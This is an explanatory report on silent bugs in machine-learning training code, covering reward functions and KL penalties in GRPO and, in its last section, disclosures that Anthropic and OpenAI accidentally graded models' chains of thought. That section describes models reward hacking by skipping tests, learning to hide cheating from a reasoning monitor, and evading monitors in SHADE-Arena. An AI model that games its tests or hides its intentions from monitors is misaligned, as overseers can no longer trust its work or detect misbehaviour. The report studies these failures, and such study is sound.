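Researchers have also collected silent bugs from public discussions. Tambon and colleagues examined bug reports about Keras. Hong, Sun and colleagues searched PyTorch's forum for mistakes in users' own code (*Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*). *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* covers bugs in torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler.

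| Study | What the researchers searched | Silent bugs | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 1,168 closed Keras bug reports | 77 | Wrong calculation (30%) |
| Hong and colleagues | 14,523 forum posts | 365 | Mistakes in training and execution (54%) |
| *Demystifying the Silence* | 2,542 reports mentioning torch.compile | 116 | Errors in optimizing or translating operations (38%) |

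Hong's collection contains only bugs that somebody noticed, so it probably lacks the most deceptive faults. About 81% of its bugs produced abnormal output, such as a loss that did not fall or an accuracy stuck at zero. Amazon's team instead tested runs whether or not anything looked wrong, so it could find faults that no user would have reported.

In the Keras collection, wrong parameter settings were the second most common type (21%), followed by misleading messages (19%) and errors in saving or reloading a model (13%). Tambon and colleagues could identify the root cause of only 29 bugs. They classified 14 as processing errors, five as logic errors and four as confusion between data types.

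Keras's internal engine, which users are not supposed to access directly, had the most silent bugs of any part of Keras, 19 of the 77. In one bug report, a user set the learning rate to zero partway through training. The program printed a learning rate of zero, but the parameter still moved from 0.90 to 0.80 in the next step because the optimizer was using a different value. The user could detect the fault only by looking at the parameter itself. In another case, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. A user would see this immediately only if they tested the reloaded model before putting it into use.

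Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 TensorFlow users. About 73% considered silent bugs more troublesome than ordinary ones, and 45% said they had encountered a wrong calculation. One respondent wrote about wrong parameter settings: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Respondents couldn't report bugs they hadn't noticed, so the true share who had encountered a wrong calculation could be higher.

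### Mistakes in hand-written training code

The PyTorch forum posts show what can go wrong when people write more of the program themselves. Hong and colleagues attributed 196 of the 365 bugs to training and execution, 90 to the model, 59 to the data and 20 to the use of graphics processors. The largest specific group was 62 bugs involving the wrong loss or activation function. In another 56, the programmer had left out or misplaced a training operation, often the one that resets the gradients.

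A common mistake with the loss function can leave a convincing curve. A classifier first produces a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss already applies softmax, but some programmers apply it themselves as well. The loss function then treats probabilities between 0 and 1 as if they were raw scores. With ten classes, even a perfect prediction, which gives the right class 1 and the others 0, has a loss of

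$$-\ln\left(\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0}\right) \approx 1.46$$

A network that has learned nothing starts at about 2.30 with or without the extra softmax. The faulty curve can fall smoothly from there, but it can never go below 1.46. Someone who sees it level off may conclude that the problem is difficult or the network too small. If they know that the loss should be able to approach zero, they can test whether it does by training on a handful of examples, which a working network should memorize.

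Hong and colleagues point out that a programmer who forgets to reset the gradients might improve the dataset, get better results and wrongly conclude that the data had been at fault. They also found that programmers with more than a year's experience still asked about simple silent bugs.

Someone who trains a standard model with the Trainer is unlikely to make either mistake, since the Trainer resets the gradients and the model normally computes its own loss. They would still have to check the data and could still freeze the wrong parameters. In one bug that Gwardys tested, a programmer wanted to keep an existing network fixed and train a new final layer. The program froze the new layer too, and only some normalization parameters could change. Gwardys's tool flagged the fault because the model failed to memorize a small batch. A user could also have found it by listing the trainable parameters.

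However, checking only the model would miss most real faults. Such a check could not have caught six of the nine silent bugs that Gwardys examined in one collection of PyTorch bugs, or 15 of the 18 silent errors that TrainCheck's developers had published. The missed faults were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, the data pipeline or the software that coordinates several processors. An explicit training loop lets the user see some of that code, but not the parts that libraries handle.

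### Bugs in the compiler

One line of code turns on torch.compile, which should produce the same results faster. But *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* reports that of 296 reports PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over one year, 57 concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs. Only compiler crashes were more common, with 58 reports.

Of the 116 bugs studied in detail, 44 were in the optimization or translation of individual operations, 39 in memory management and 23 in the compiler's record of what the model does. The most common specific problem, with 25 bugs, arises when a program changes an array in place. When two variables refer to the same memory, changing one should change the other. If the compiler fails to track the shared memory, one variable keeps an old value or changes when it should not.

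Another kind of bug occurs when the compiler reuses an outdated translation of a model. To save time, the compiler keeps its translation and checks whether it is still valid before using it again. In one example, a model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the check did not detect that a counter inside the model had changed.

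Some compiler bugs do show up in the loss curve. One stopped OLMo, a large language model, from converging. The model's developers would have seen from the curve that something was wrong, but they would still have had to rule out the data, the learning rate and their own code before attributing the failure to the compiler.

Users can check a compiled model by turning the compiler off and running the same inputs again. They don't need to know how the compiler works, but they do need to suspect it and compare enough outputs. In the counter example, the first four answers are correct, so someone who compared only the first would have concluded that the compiled model was working. Specialists also miss many of these bugs. The researchers tried five leading methods for testing compilers, which together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark and none of those that arose while the compiler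 was recording what the model does.

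## How do reward and reinforcement learning bugs stay hidden?

The loss curve is less informative in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a falling loss means that the model fits its training data better. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so these scores, called advantages, add up to zero across the group. On answers the current model has just generated, the reported loss is therefore little more than the KL penalty. In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported a loss of zero. A reassuring reply showed that multiplying the model's final distance from the reference model (0.00055) by the weight of the penalty (0.04) gives almost exactly the tiny loss in the user's log. The model was still learning, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different answer, and those gradients do not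 cancel.

People therefore tend to watch the average reward instead, which has a different weakness.

### Why a rising reward proves little

Suppose a developer wants answers with a high reward $R$, but the code computes $\tilde R$ instead. Training raises the average of $\tilde R$, which the software also plots. If the code has the sign wrong, so that $\tilde R = -R$, the curve rises while the answers get worse. The developer can't see the mistake in the curve because the software uses the same faulty function to train the model and to measure its progress.

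OpenAI had an accident like this in 2019, while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people preferred. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI, this would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. The people rating the text had been told to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and only noticed the problem after it had finished.

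The bug was in the researchers' own code, so no high-level tool hid it from them. Anyone who had read a few of the model's answers would have noticed it at once, but today's tools don't necessarily show people those answers. According to Hugging Face, the GRPO trainer by default neither evaluates the model during training nor logs its answers. A user who accepts these defaults sees the reward rise but doesn't see the evaluation results or the answers, the two things most likely to show that the reward is wrong. Hugging Face documents both settings, and each takes one line to change.

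Most reward faults are less dramatic than a flipped sign. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, catalogues failures from training runs on one or a few graphics processors. In one, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book includes a guide that starts from what the user sees:

| Symptom | What Verma suggests checking first |
|---|---|
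| Reward stays at zero | Variation within each group, the code that extracts answers, the reward for format |
| Reward rises but test scores fall | The separate parts of the reward, and how the model behaves |
| Reward is above zero but the model solves no more problems | Whether the task is within the model's reach |
| Answers change after a speed-up | How far they differ from those of a slower, more precise version |

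Such a guide helps people who have already noticed a symptom. People need an evaluation to notice that test scores have fallen, and a small one can mislead them. In another of Verma's cases, the results ranked differently on 500 test examples than on 36.

### Small traps in reward functions

Users usually write the reward function themselves, even when a library does everything else. TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the GRPO trainer, lets a reward function return no score for an example it does not apply to. Hugging Face explains that the trainer then uses only the scores from the other functions. If no function returns a score, the code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* prints a warning and counts the reward as zero.

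A score of zero can still encourage an answer. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If a group contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one that the checker could not score, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.25. The unscored answer's reward is above average, so the update makes that answer more probable. A model trained this way could learn to write answers that the checker can't process.

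The same example in Hugging Face's documentation contains a mistake that triggers this behaviour. The example mixes maths and programming problems and labels the programming ones "code", but the reward function for programming looks for the label "coding". Neither the maths function nor the programming function scores those problems, so every answer to them gets a reward of zero and an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from half the data. The average reward can still rise from −0.5 to 0.5 as the model improves at maths. But the trainer also prints the warning, reports no value for the programming reward, and reports that at least half the groups have identical rewards, so a user who misses all of these signs has been inattentive.

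Another example in the documentation extracts a maths answer from `\boxed{}`, using a pattern that stops at the first closing brace. This works for `\boxed{2}`, but from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` it extracts only `\frac{1`. That does not match the right answer, so the function marks every correct fraction written this way as wrong. The trainer gives no warning because the function has returned a valid score. The pattern is visible in the user's own program, but to find the fault a user would need to know how such patterns work or test the function on a fraction.

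A default setting can have a similar effect. The trainer cuts off answers after 256 tokens unless the user changes the limit. The reward function gives zero to any answer cut off before its box, however good the reasoning was. The reward may then rise because the model learns to write shorter answers. Hugging Face offers an option to leave unfinished answers out of training and cites research that recommends it, but the option is off by default. The 256-token limit is a poor default for long reasoning, but it is well documented, and the trainer logs the share of answers it cuts off.

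A reward function can also score text that its developers meant to leave alone, including the chain of thought.

### A KL penalty that does nothing on average

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage when the reward is imperfect, by keeping the model close to a reference model. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the model produces text $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's probability. The KL divergence is an average over the model's own text:

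$$\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

Programs can't add this up over every possible text, so they estimate it from samples. The obvious estimate for one sample is the expression in the brackets, $\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$. It is correct on average, and it seems natural to add it to the loss and let the software compute the gradient.

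Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that the resulting penalty has no effect on average. The reference model is fixed, so only $\log \pi(x)$ contributes to the gradient, and its expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(x)\right] = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(x)}{\pi(x)} = \nabla \sum_x \pi(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

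The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1.

The software goes wrong because it treats the sampled text as fixed. Changing the parameters also changes which texts the model is likely to write, and automatic differentiation does not follow that effect back through the sampling. The correct gradient includes it:

$$\nabla \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\left(\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)\nabla \log \pi(x)\right]$$

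For example, suppose a model can write only "yes" or "no", and a logistic function turns its single parameter into the probability of "yes". The model writes "yes" 80% of the time, while the reference model does so 50% of the time. The correct gradient is 0.22, which moves the model back towards 50%. With the faulty version, each "yes" gives a gradient of 0.2 and each "no" gives −0.8, so the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Individual updates still move the parameter, but in random directions.

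### The estimate that GRPO uses

GRPO uses another estimate, proposed by the researcher John Schulman. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)/\pi(x)$, it is

$$r - 1 - \log r$$

This is also correct on average, and it usually varies less between samples. When used in the loss, it does pull the model towards the reference, but Tang and Munos showed that its expected gradient is that of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$, with the two models swapped. In the yes-or-no example, the expected gradient is 0.30 instead of 0.22.

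Both versions of the penalty are lowest when the model equals the reference, but they lead to different models once a reward is added. With penalty weight $\beta$ and reward $R$, the best model under the intended penalty has $\pi(x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$. Under the swapped penalty, $\pi(x)$ equals $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)/(\lambda - R(x))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

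Suppose the reward function has a loophole that the reference model exploits in one of every thousand answers. Answers that exploit it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. With a penalty weight of 0.2, these formulas give a model that exploits the loophole 13% of the time under the intended penalty and 80% of the time under the swapped one. With a weight of 0.1, the figures are 96% and 90%, so the swapped penalty is not always weaker. A developer who chose the weight for the intended penalty would get a different model from the one they planned.

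Schulman's estimate works as a penalty only because of the terms $r - 1$, which he added to reduce random variation. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. They also note that a squared version of the log ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient. An estimate's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it works as a penalty. A user could check the logged divergence, find it accurate, and still have a penalty that does nothing.

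### What the faulty penalties did in training

Tang and Munos tested the estimates on small problems where they could calculate the exact answer. They started a model far from its reference and trained it on the penalty alone. When the loss used the log ratio, the model's divergence from the reference grew over time, probably because the parameters drifted at random. Schulman's estimate reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. They found that in language models, the correct gradient mattered most when the divergence was large.

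Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on maths problems. They used each estimate in the loss, where the software differentiates it, and in the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed number that lowers an answer's score.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
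|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| Schulman's | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| Schulman's | Loss | No | Stable |

The same log ratio gives the right penalty when used in the reward but no penalty when used in the loss, where it should only add noise. Shah and colleagues tried four penalty weights, and training became unstable at two of them with Qwen and at three with Llama.

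Two of the three faulty arrangements caused visible problems. The third, GRPO's, puts Schulman's estimate in the loss and trained stably, so its users had little reason to suspect it. But Shah and colleagues found that the correct arrangement produced models that did better on maths tests and on college science questions unlike the training problems. A user would have to train a second model with the correct arrangement to notice the difference.

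The plot of the divergence doesn't help much either. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run with no KL penalty, in which the reward climbs while the divergence rises and then fluctuates, and describes this shape as healthy. A run whose penalty has no effect could look the same. The user could check by repeating a short run with the penalty's weight set to zero. If the divergence grows as fast as before, the penalty is not working.

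Hugging Face's TRL documentation gives the formula for Schulman's estimate and shows where it enters the loss, so users can see the choice. It says the term penalizes deviations from the reference model, but not that the gradient belongs to the swapped divergence. Reading the documentation would therefore help only someone who could do the derivation. Writing the code by hand would not have helped either, because Tang and Munos found the same loss in the pseudocode of the paper that introduced GRPO. This favours the rival explanation, that such faults are hard to notice at any level of abstraction. Most TRL users also avoid the problem because the penalty's default weight is zero and they never turn it on.

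### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Setting `use_vllm=True` in Hugging Face's trainer can speed up training by generating rollouts with vLLM, a program built to run language models quickly. A different program still computes the gradients.

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that vLLM and the training program can give the same token different probabilities, even though both load the same weights. With Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were large for some tokens, and in extreme cases vLLM gave a token a probability of 1 while the training program gave it 0. Hugging Face attributes such gaps to differences in numerical precision and to hardware-specific optimizations.

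The gap matters because of an assumption in the algorithm. A simple method called REINFORCE multiplies the reward for each answer by the gradient of its log probability. The update is correct on average if the answers come from the model in training, $\pi_{\text{train}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{train}}}\left[R(x)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{train}}(x)\right]$$

When vLLM generates the answers, the average is over $x \sim \pi_{\text{rollout}}$ instead, while the gradient still comes from $\pi_{\text{train}}$. The model then learns from text that a slightly different model generated. Researchers call this off-policy training, and Yao and colleagues point out that it happens here even when the user has chosen an on-policy method.

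Rare tokens cause the most trouble. *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)*, a documentation page for verl, another reinforcement learning library, compares two engines running Qwen3-30B-A3B with identical weights. The ratio between their probabilities varies widely for unlikely tokens. If one engine gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the other 0.0004, the ratio is 4, though the difference hardly affects what the model writes. GRPO normally limits its updates with a ratio of this kind, so it can restrict changes to rare tokens too much. DPPO limits the difference between the probabilities instead. In verl's comparison, DPPO trained stably, while methods with no limit or a badly chosen one had a growing mismatch and eventually collapsed.

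### Correcting for the mismatch

The standard correction is importance sampling, which gives more weight to answers that the rollout engine writes too rarely and less to those it writes too often. It relies on an identity, which swift's *training inference mismatch* applies to GRPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[f(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the training program's probability and $q$ is the rollout engine's. If vLLM gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the training program gives it 0.3, the token's weight is 0.5.

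A few very large weights could dominate an update, so libraries usually cap them. Yao and colleagues proposed this method, called truncated importance sampling. At least four other libraries had adopted it by late August 2025, and TRL added it in September.

The correction can itself make long answers lose most of their influence on training without any error message. A program can apply it to each token or to a whole answer, and according to verl's *Rollout Correction*, the weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the training program's probabilities are on average 0.1% lower than the rollout engine's, an answer of 5,000 tokens gets a weight of $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.007, and the model learns almost nothing from it. The ratios do tend to fall below 1, because the rollout engine more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training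 program does.

Hugging Face's documentation contradicts itself about which version TRL applies by default. One entry describes capping each token's weight, but the list of settings describes discarding a whole answer if its weight exceeds 3. Even a careful reader could misunderstand which answers the model learns from.

The correction also requires the probabilities that vLLM actually sampled from. In the discussion of TRL's change, *Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*, LeonEricsson (2025) noted that the released version of vLLM could not return these, and left that improvement for later. The correction could therefore be inexact for people who used settings that change the probabilities, such as a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens.

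Developers can also make the two programs agree more closely. Hugging Face describes using higher precision in the last layer of the rollout engine, or writing the low-level code so that both programs produce identical results. As of November 2025, the second approach was still considerably slower. Closer agreement also helps the people who eventually use the model, because they will use it through an inference engine such as vLLM. If the programs disagree, an update that improves the model as the training program computes it may not improve the version they use.

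This case is stronger evidence of concealment than the KL error is. The interface presents vLLM as a way to save time, but turning it on before September 2025 also changed the algorithm without correcting for the change. Someone who generated rollouts and computed gradients with the same program would have avoided the mismatch but trained much more slowly. However, anyone who connected vLLM to their own training loop would have had the same mismatch, as did the specialists who built these libraries. TRL now documents the mismatch, corrects it by default and logs its size.

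### The bug in TRL's corrected penalty

Importance sampling can also repair the KL penalty. TRL has an option, based on the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper, that multiplies each token's KL estimate by

$$\omega_t = \frac{\pi(x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer. On fresh answers the two models are the same, so $\omega_t$ equals 1 and the penalty keeps its value. But $\omega_t$ still depends on the parameters, and differentiating it supplies the part of the gradient that was missing. In the yes-or-no example, it adds −0.08 to 0.30 and restores the correct 0.22.

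*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in this option that a TRL contributor fixed in pull request 6594 (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). TRL also lets users replace the separate ratios for an answer's tokens with a single ratio for the whole answer. With that setting, the code used the single ratio for the KL correction too, but DeepSeek's formula requires a separate ratio for each token.

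Suppose an answer has four tokens with KL estimates of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. The proper correction applies 0.4 to the last token, which is the one that differs from the reference model. The faulty code applies the average, 0.1, to all four. In a 200-token answer, the faulty code gives each token's own estimate a weight of only 1/200 in that token's correction, and the other 199 estimates get the rest of the weight.

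The code ran without an error because array libraries can multiply a column of ratios by a table of token values, repeating each ratio across its row. Depending on the setting, the same variable held either one ratio per token or one ratio per row. The setting was legitimate, so a user had no reason to suspect it.

The source code from before the fix confirms Bajaj's main point but not all the details. Bajaj puts the reference model's probability in the denominator of the ratio, but the code uses the probability from the model that wrote the answer. Bajaj also describes the single ratio as an ordinary average of the token ratios, while the code averages their logarithms.

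Bajaj also overstates how many people the bug could have affected. According to Bajaj, it corrupted every run that used a single ratio per answer. In the code, it needed three settings together:

1. The weight of the KL penalty was above zero.
2. The KL correction was on.
3. The trainer used a single ratio per answer.

None of these options is the default. The recipe for single-ratio training in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the penalty weight to zero, so anyone who followed it would have avoided the bug. The people at risk had turned on specialized options and were probably more expert than most users.

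### Could a measurement during training have caught it?

Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have exposed the bug without an outside specification to compare against. A contributor found it by comparing TRL's code with DeepSeek's published formula. Bajaj adds that the loss fell normally, the reward rose and the test scores looked plausible, but presents no data from an affected run. The claim about the loss is doubtful because, in this kind of training, the reported loss on fresh answers is roughly the KL penalty. That penalty starts at zero and cannot be negative, so a healthy loss would rise at first.

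The argument is right about the usual plots. When the answers are fresh, every ratio equals 1, so the correct and faulty versions produce the same loss and divergence, and only their gradients differ. When the trainer reuses older answers, the reported divergence can differ too, but a user would not know the correct value.

Even the usual test for a wrong gradient would have missed this bug. The test changes a parameter slightly, measures how the loss changes, and compares the result with the computed gradient. The two would agree here because the software correctly differentiated the wrong formula.

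Other measurements would have revealed the bug. Bajaj's own table of detection methods lists an audit of the token ratios, which the program already had in memory. A developer could also compare the gradient from DeepSeek's formula with TRL's on one batch, as Amazon's Plumbline does with other parts of a run, or use a model small enough to calculate the exact KL gradient, as Tang and Munos did. All of these checks can run before or during training, though they need an independent statement of what the code should compute. Bajaj's claim holds for the loss, reward and test scores, but it is too strong as a claim about every possible measurement.

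Comparing two libraries also fails to expose a bug if people trust the wrong one. Another library, which supplies faster versions of the same calculations, had used the token ratios all along. A contributor noticed that its calculation differed from TRL's, assumed that TRL was right, and submitted a change that copied TRL's version into the other library's code and tests.

Hugging Face's documentation describes the option as multiplying the KL estimate by "the importance sampling ratio", but doesn't specify which ratio. A user who read every page would still have needed the source code to find the bug, so it was hidden from users. TRL's maintainers also missed it, even though they could see the code.

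## How did leading laboratories come to grade reasoning they meant to leave alone?

A reward function can also go wrong when it receives text that developers did not mean to grade. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals that a model is cheating. Some developers therefore try to withhold the chain of thought from the reward function, so that training neither rewards nor penalizes what the model writes there. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally given reward functions access to the chain of thought while training some of their leading models.

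### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment on penalizing suspicious reasoning. A model had to finish partly written programs so that they passed automatic tests. It sometimes cheated, for example by adding code that skipped the tests, and it often wrote its plan in its reasoning first, in words such as "Let's hack". A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the first and caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the code and commands.

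OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one example, the model reasoned at length about a counter in the program without clearly stating a plan to cheat, then replaced the failing check with a line that does nothing.

Suppose a model is trained with GRPO, and each attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and loses 1 if the reasoning admits to cheating. The model makes two honest attempts that fail, then passes the tests twice by cheating, but admits it in its reasoning only the first time. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO gives the unadmitted cheat an advantage of +1.73 and the other three attempts −0.58, so the update makes silent cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely.

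The monitor in this part of the experiment read only the reasoning, and OpenAI notes that the model could not have hidden such crude cheating from a monitor that also read its actions. The penalty was also strong and deliberate, and accidentally showing the reasoning to a grader may have a much smaller effect. A program that checks whether the model saved a file will ignore any reasoning it receives. But a language model that grades the quality of an answer may give a lower score when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, even if nobody asked it to judge the reasoning.

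Any damage is hard to see because the model's answers may still be good. A developer can find many reward bugs by reading the answers, but this damage consists of sentences the model no longer writes. To notice that they are missing, a developer would need to compare the model with a similar one trained without the exposure.

### Anthropic's errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that a technical error had let the reward signal take account of reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a task, which the software then scores). In all of these episodes, a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The episodes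 were concentrated in the later parts of training.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company released only to selected customers. Reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the February document had described only the smaller of two errors in Opus 4.6. The larger error also affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

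In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), the AI safety research group Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the first error. That is a reasonable standard, though Mythos Preview may already have been in training by then. Redwood also described an older case in which Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to training, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid training on reasoning.

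Anthropic does not know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at leaving things out of it. Some results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor, suggest this. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

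These results don't show that the exposure was responsible. More capable models may just be better at the task. The models also learn early in training from reasoning that older Claude models wrote, and some of those older models had incentives to leave harmful content out. The newer models also sometimes write reasoning-like text in their replies, which reward functions are supposed to score, and the habits they learn there could carry over to their reasoning. Anthropic suggested these last two explanations for Opus 4.6 before it disclosed the larger error.

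Another test checked whether models might hide information in the wording of their reasoning. Anthropic took the model from which it had made Opus 4.6 and trained one copy on 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning and another on paraphrases of them. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably contained no useful hidden information. But the test is weak evidence about whether models leave thoughts out of their reasoning, because a paraphrase can't restore what was never written down.

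### Checks that looked for something else

Anthropic had two safeguards that might have been expected to help. Before training, it examined the environments, meaning the tasks and the software that scores them. Anthropic says this review found numerous problems, including ways to earn rewards by cheating, but that it has not measured how many problems the review misses. During training, an automated monitor looked for bad behaviour. In the company's tests, a key part of that monitor reliably caught about 90% of known examples of cheating.

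Both safeguards, as Anthropic describes them, concern what an environment encourages or what a model does. A model can behave well in an episode while the reward code reads its reasoning, so even a monitor that reliably detects misbehaviour could have missed all of these episodes.

An outside review did not reveal the error either. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received an unredacted report on the risks of Opus 4.6 and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticizes several of the company's arguments but does not mention exposed reasoning. METR was checking written claims and the evidence for them, not the training code, so it had little chance of finding the error. It did learn that an automated scan for environments that encourage power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of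 environments, and it recommended that Anthropic test how easily its scans could miss problems.

Anthropic wrote that the mistakes it found while developing Mythos Preview posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### OpenAI's scan of its past runs

After the Anthropic disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when training grades the chain of thought, applied it to past training runs, and found that this had happened with several released models.

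OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its report and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* names two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The fault was in the graders, which are language models that read a rollout and produce a score that helps determine the reward. An affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though Redwood was unsure whether that is a share of all the reinforcement learning or only one portion.

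OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Redwood mostly agreed, but pointed out what each piece of evidence could miss.

| What OpenAI did | What it found | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not | They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions | A change in a small share of the scores |
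| Tracked a monitorability score through the affected training | The score stayed fairly constant | The loss of rare statements that the score does not measure |
| Repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant | The exposure had not affected the monitorability score | The same rare statements, and any effect specific to GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose training OpenAI did not repeat |
| Graded reasoning on purpose in separate experiments | The properties it measured did not change substantially | Other properties that might change after less training |

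The last row is good evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, because all but one of the experiments graded more samples than were graded by accident in any released model. But Redwood was more concerned about whether a model occasionally states a goal its developers would not want it to have.

Redwood gives an example of damage that the evidence would not rule out. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand rollouts that the affected grader scored, and the grader had penalized it each time. The penalty would have applied to 0.0015% of all rollouts. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model could have learned to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, which would have left its monitorability score unchanged.

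The comparison of graders could not detect an effect as small as an extra 1% of disagreement. Redwood supposes that two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time even if neither sees the reasoning, which would hide the extra 1%. An effect that small could still matter in a very large training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the exposure had changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, it would have influenced training on up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI treats the actual size of its runs as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't check this guess.

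Redwood put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It also thought the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt by the model to do something harmful. The greater loss would be evidence of bad intentions before the model acted on them. These judgements depend on trusting OpenAI, and Redwood wrote that the report would not convince a reader who assumed the company had published only favourable results.

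OpenAI separately measures how well a model can deliberately control its reasoning, and first published this measure for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reasoning models almost always fail at this, and OpenAI regards that as a good sign. This failure does make deliberate concealment less likely, but a model can leave out something that training has discouraged without deliberate control, so the result doesn't settle whether the accidental grading did harm.

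### Was abstraction the cause?

The public version of Anthropic's risk update does not explain what the technical error was, and the company removed some text from that part to protect its intellectual property. Redwood's review does not discuss how OpenAI's graders came to receive the reasoning. Any account of the cause is therefore partly guesswork.

Redwood offers a possible explanation for Anthropic's case, which it introduces with the words "wildly speculate". Many groups were probably building environments at the same time, and any of them could have exposed the reasoning to grading by mistake. Perhaps nobody was responsible for preventing this. Redwood adds that protecting readable reasoning was not a top priority because Anthropic's arguments for the safety of its models did not rely much on it.

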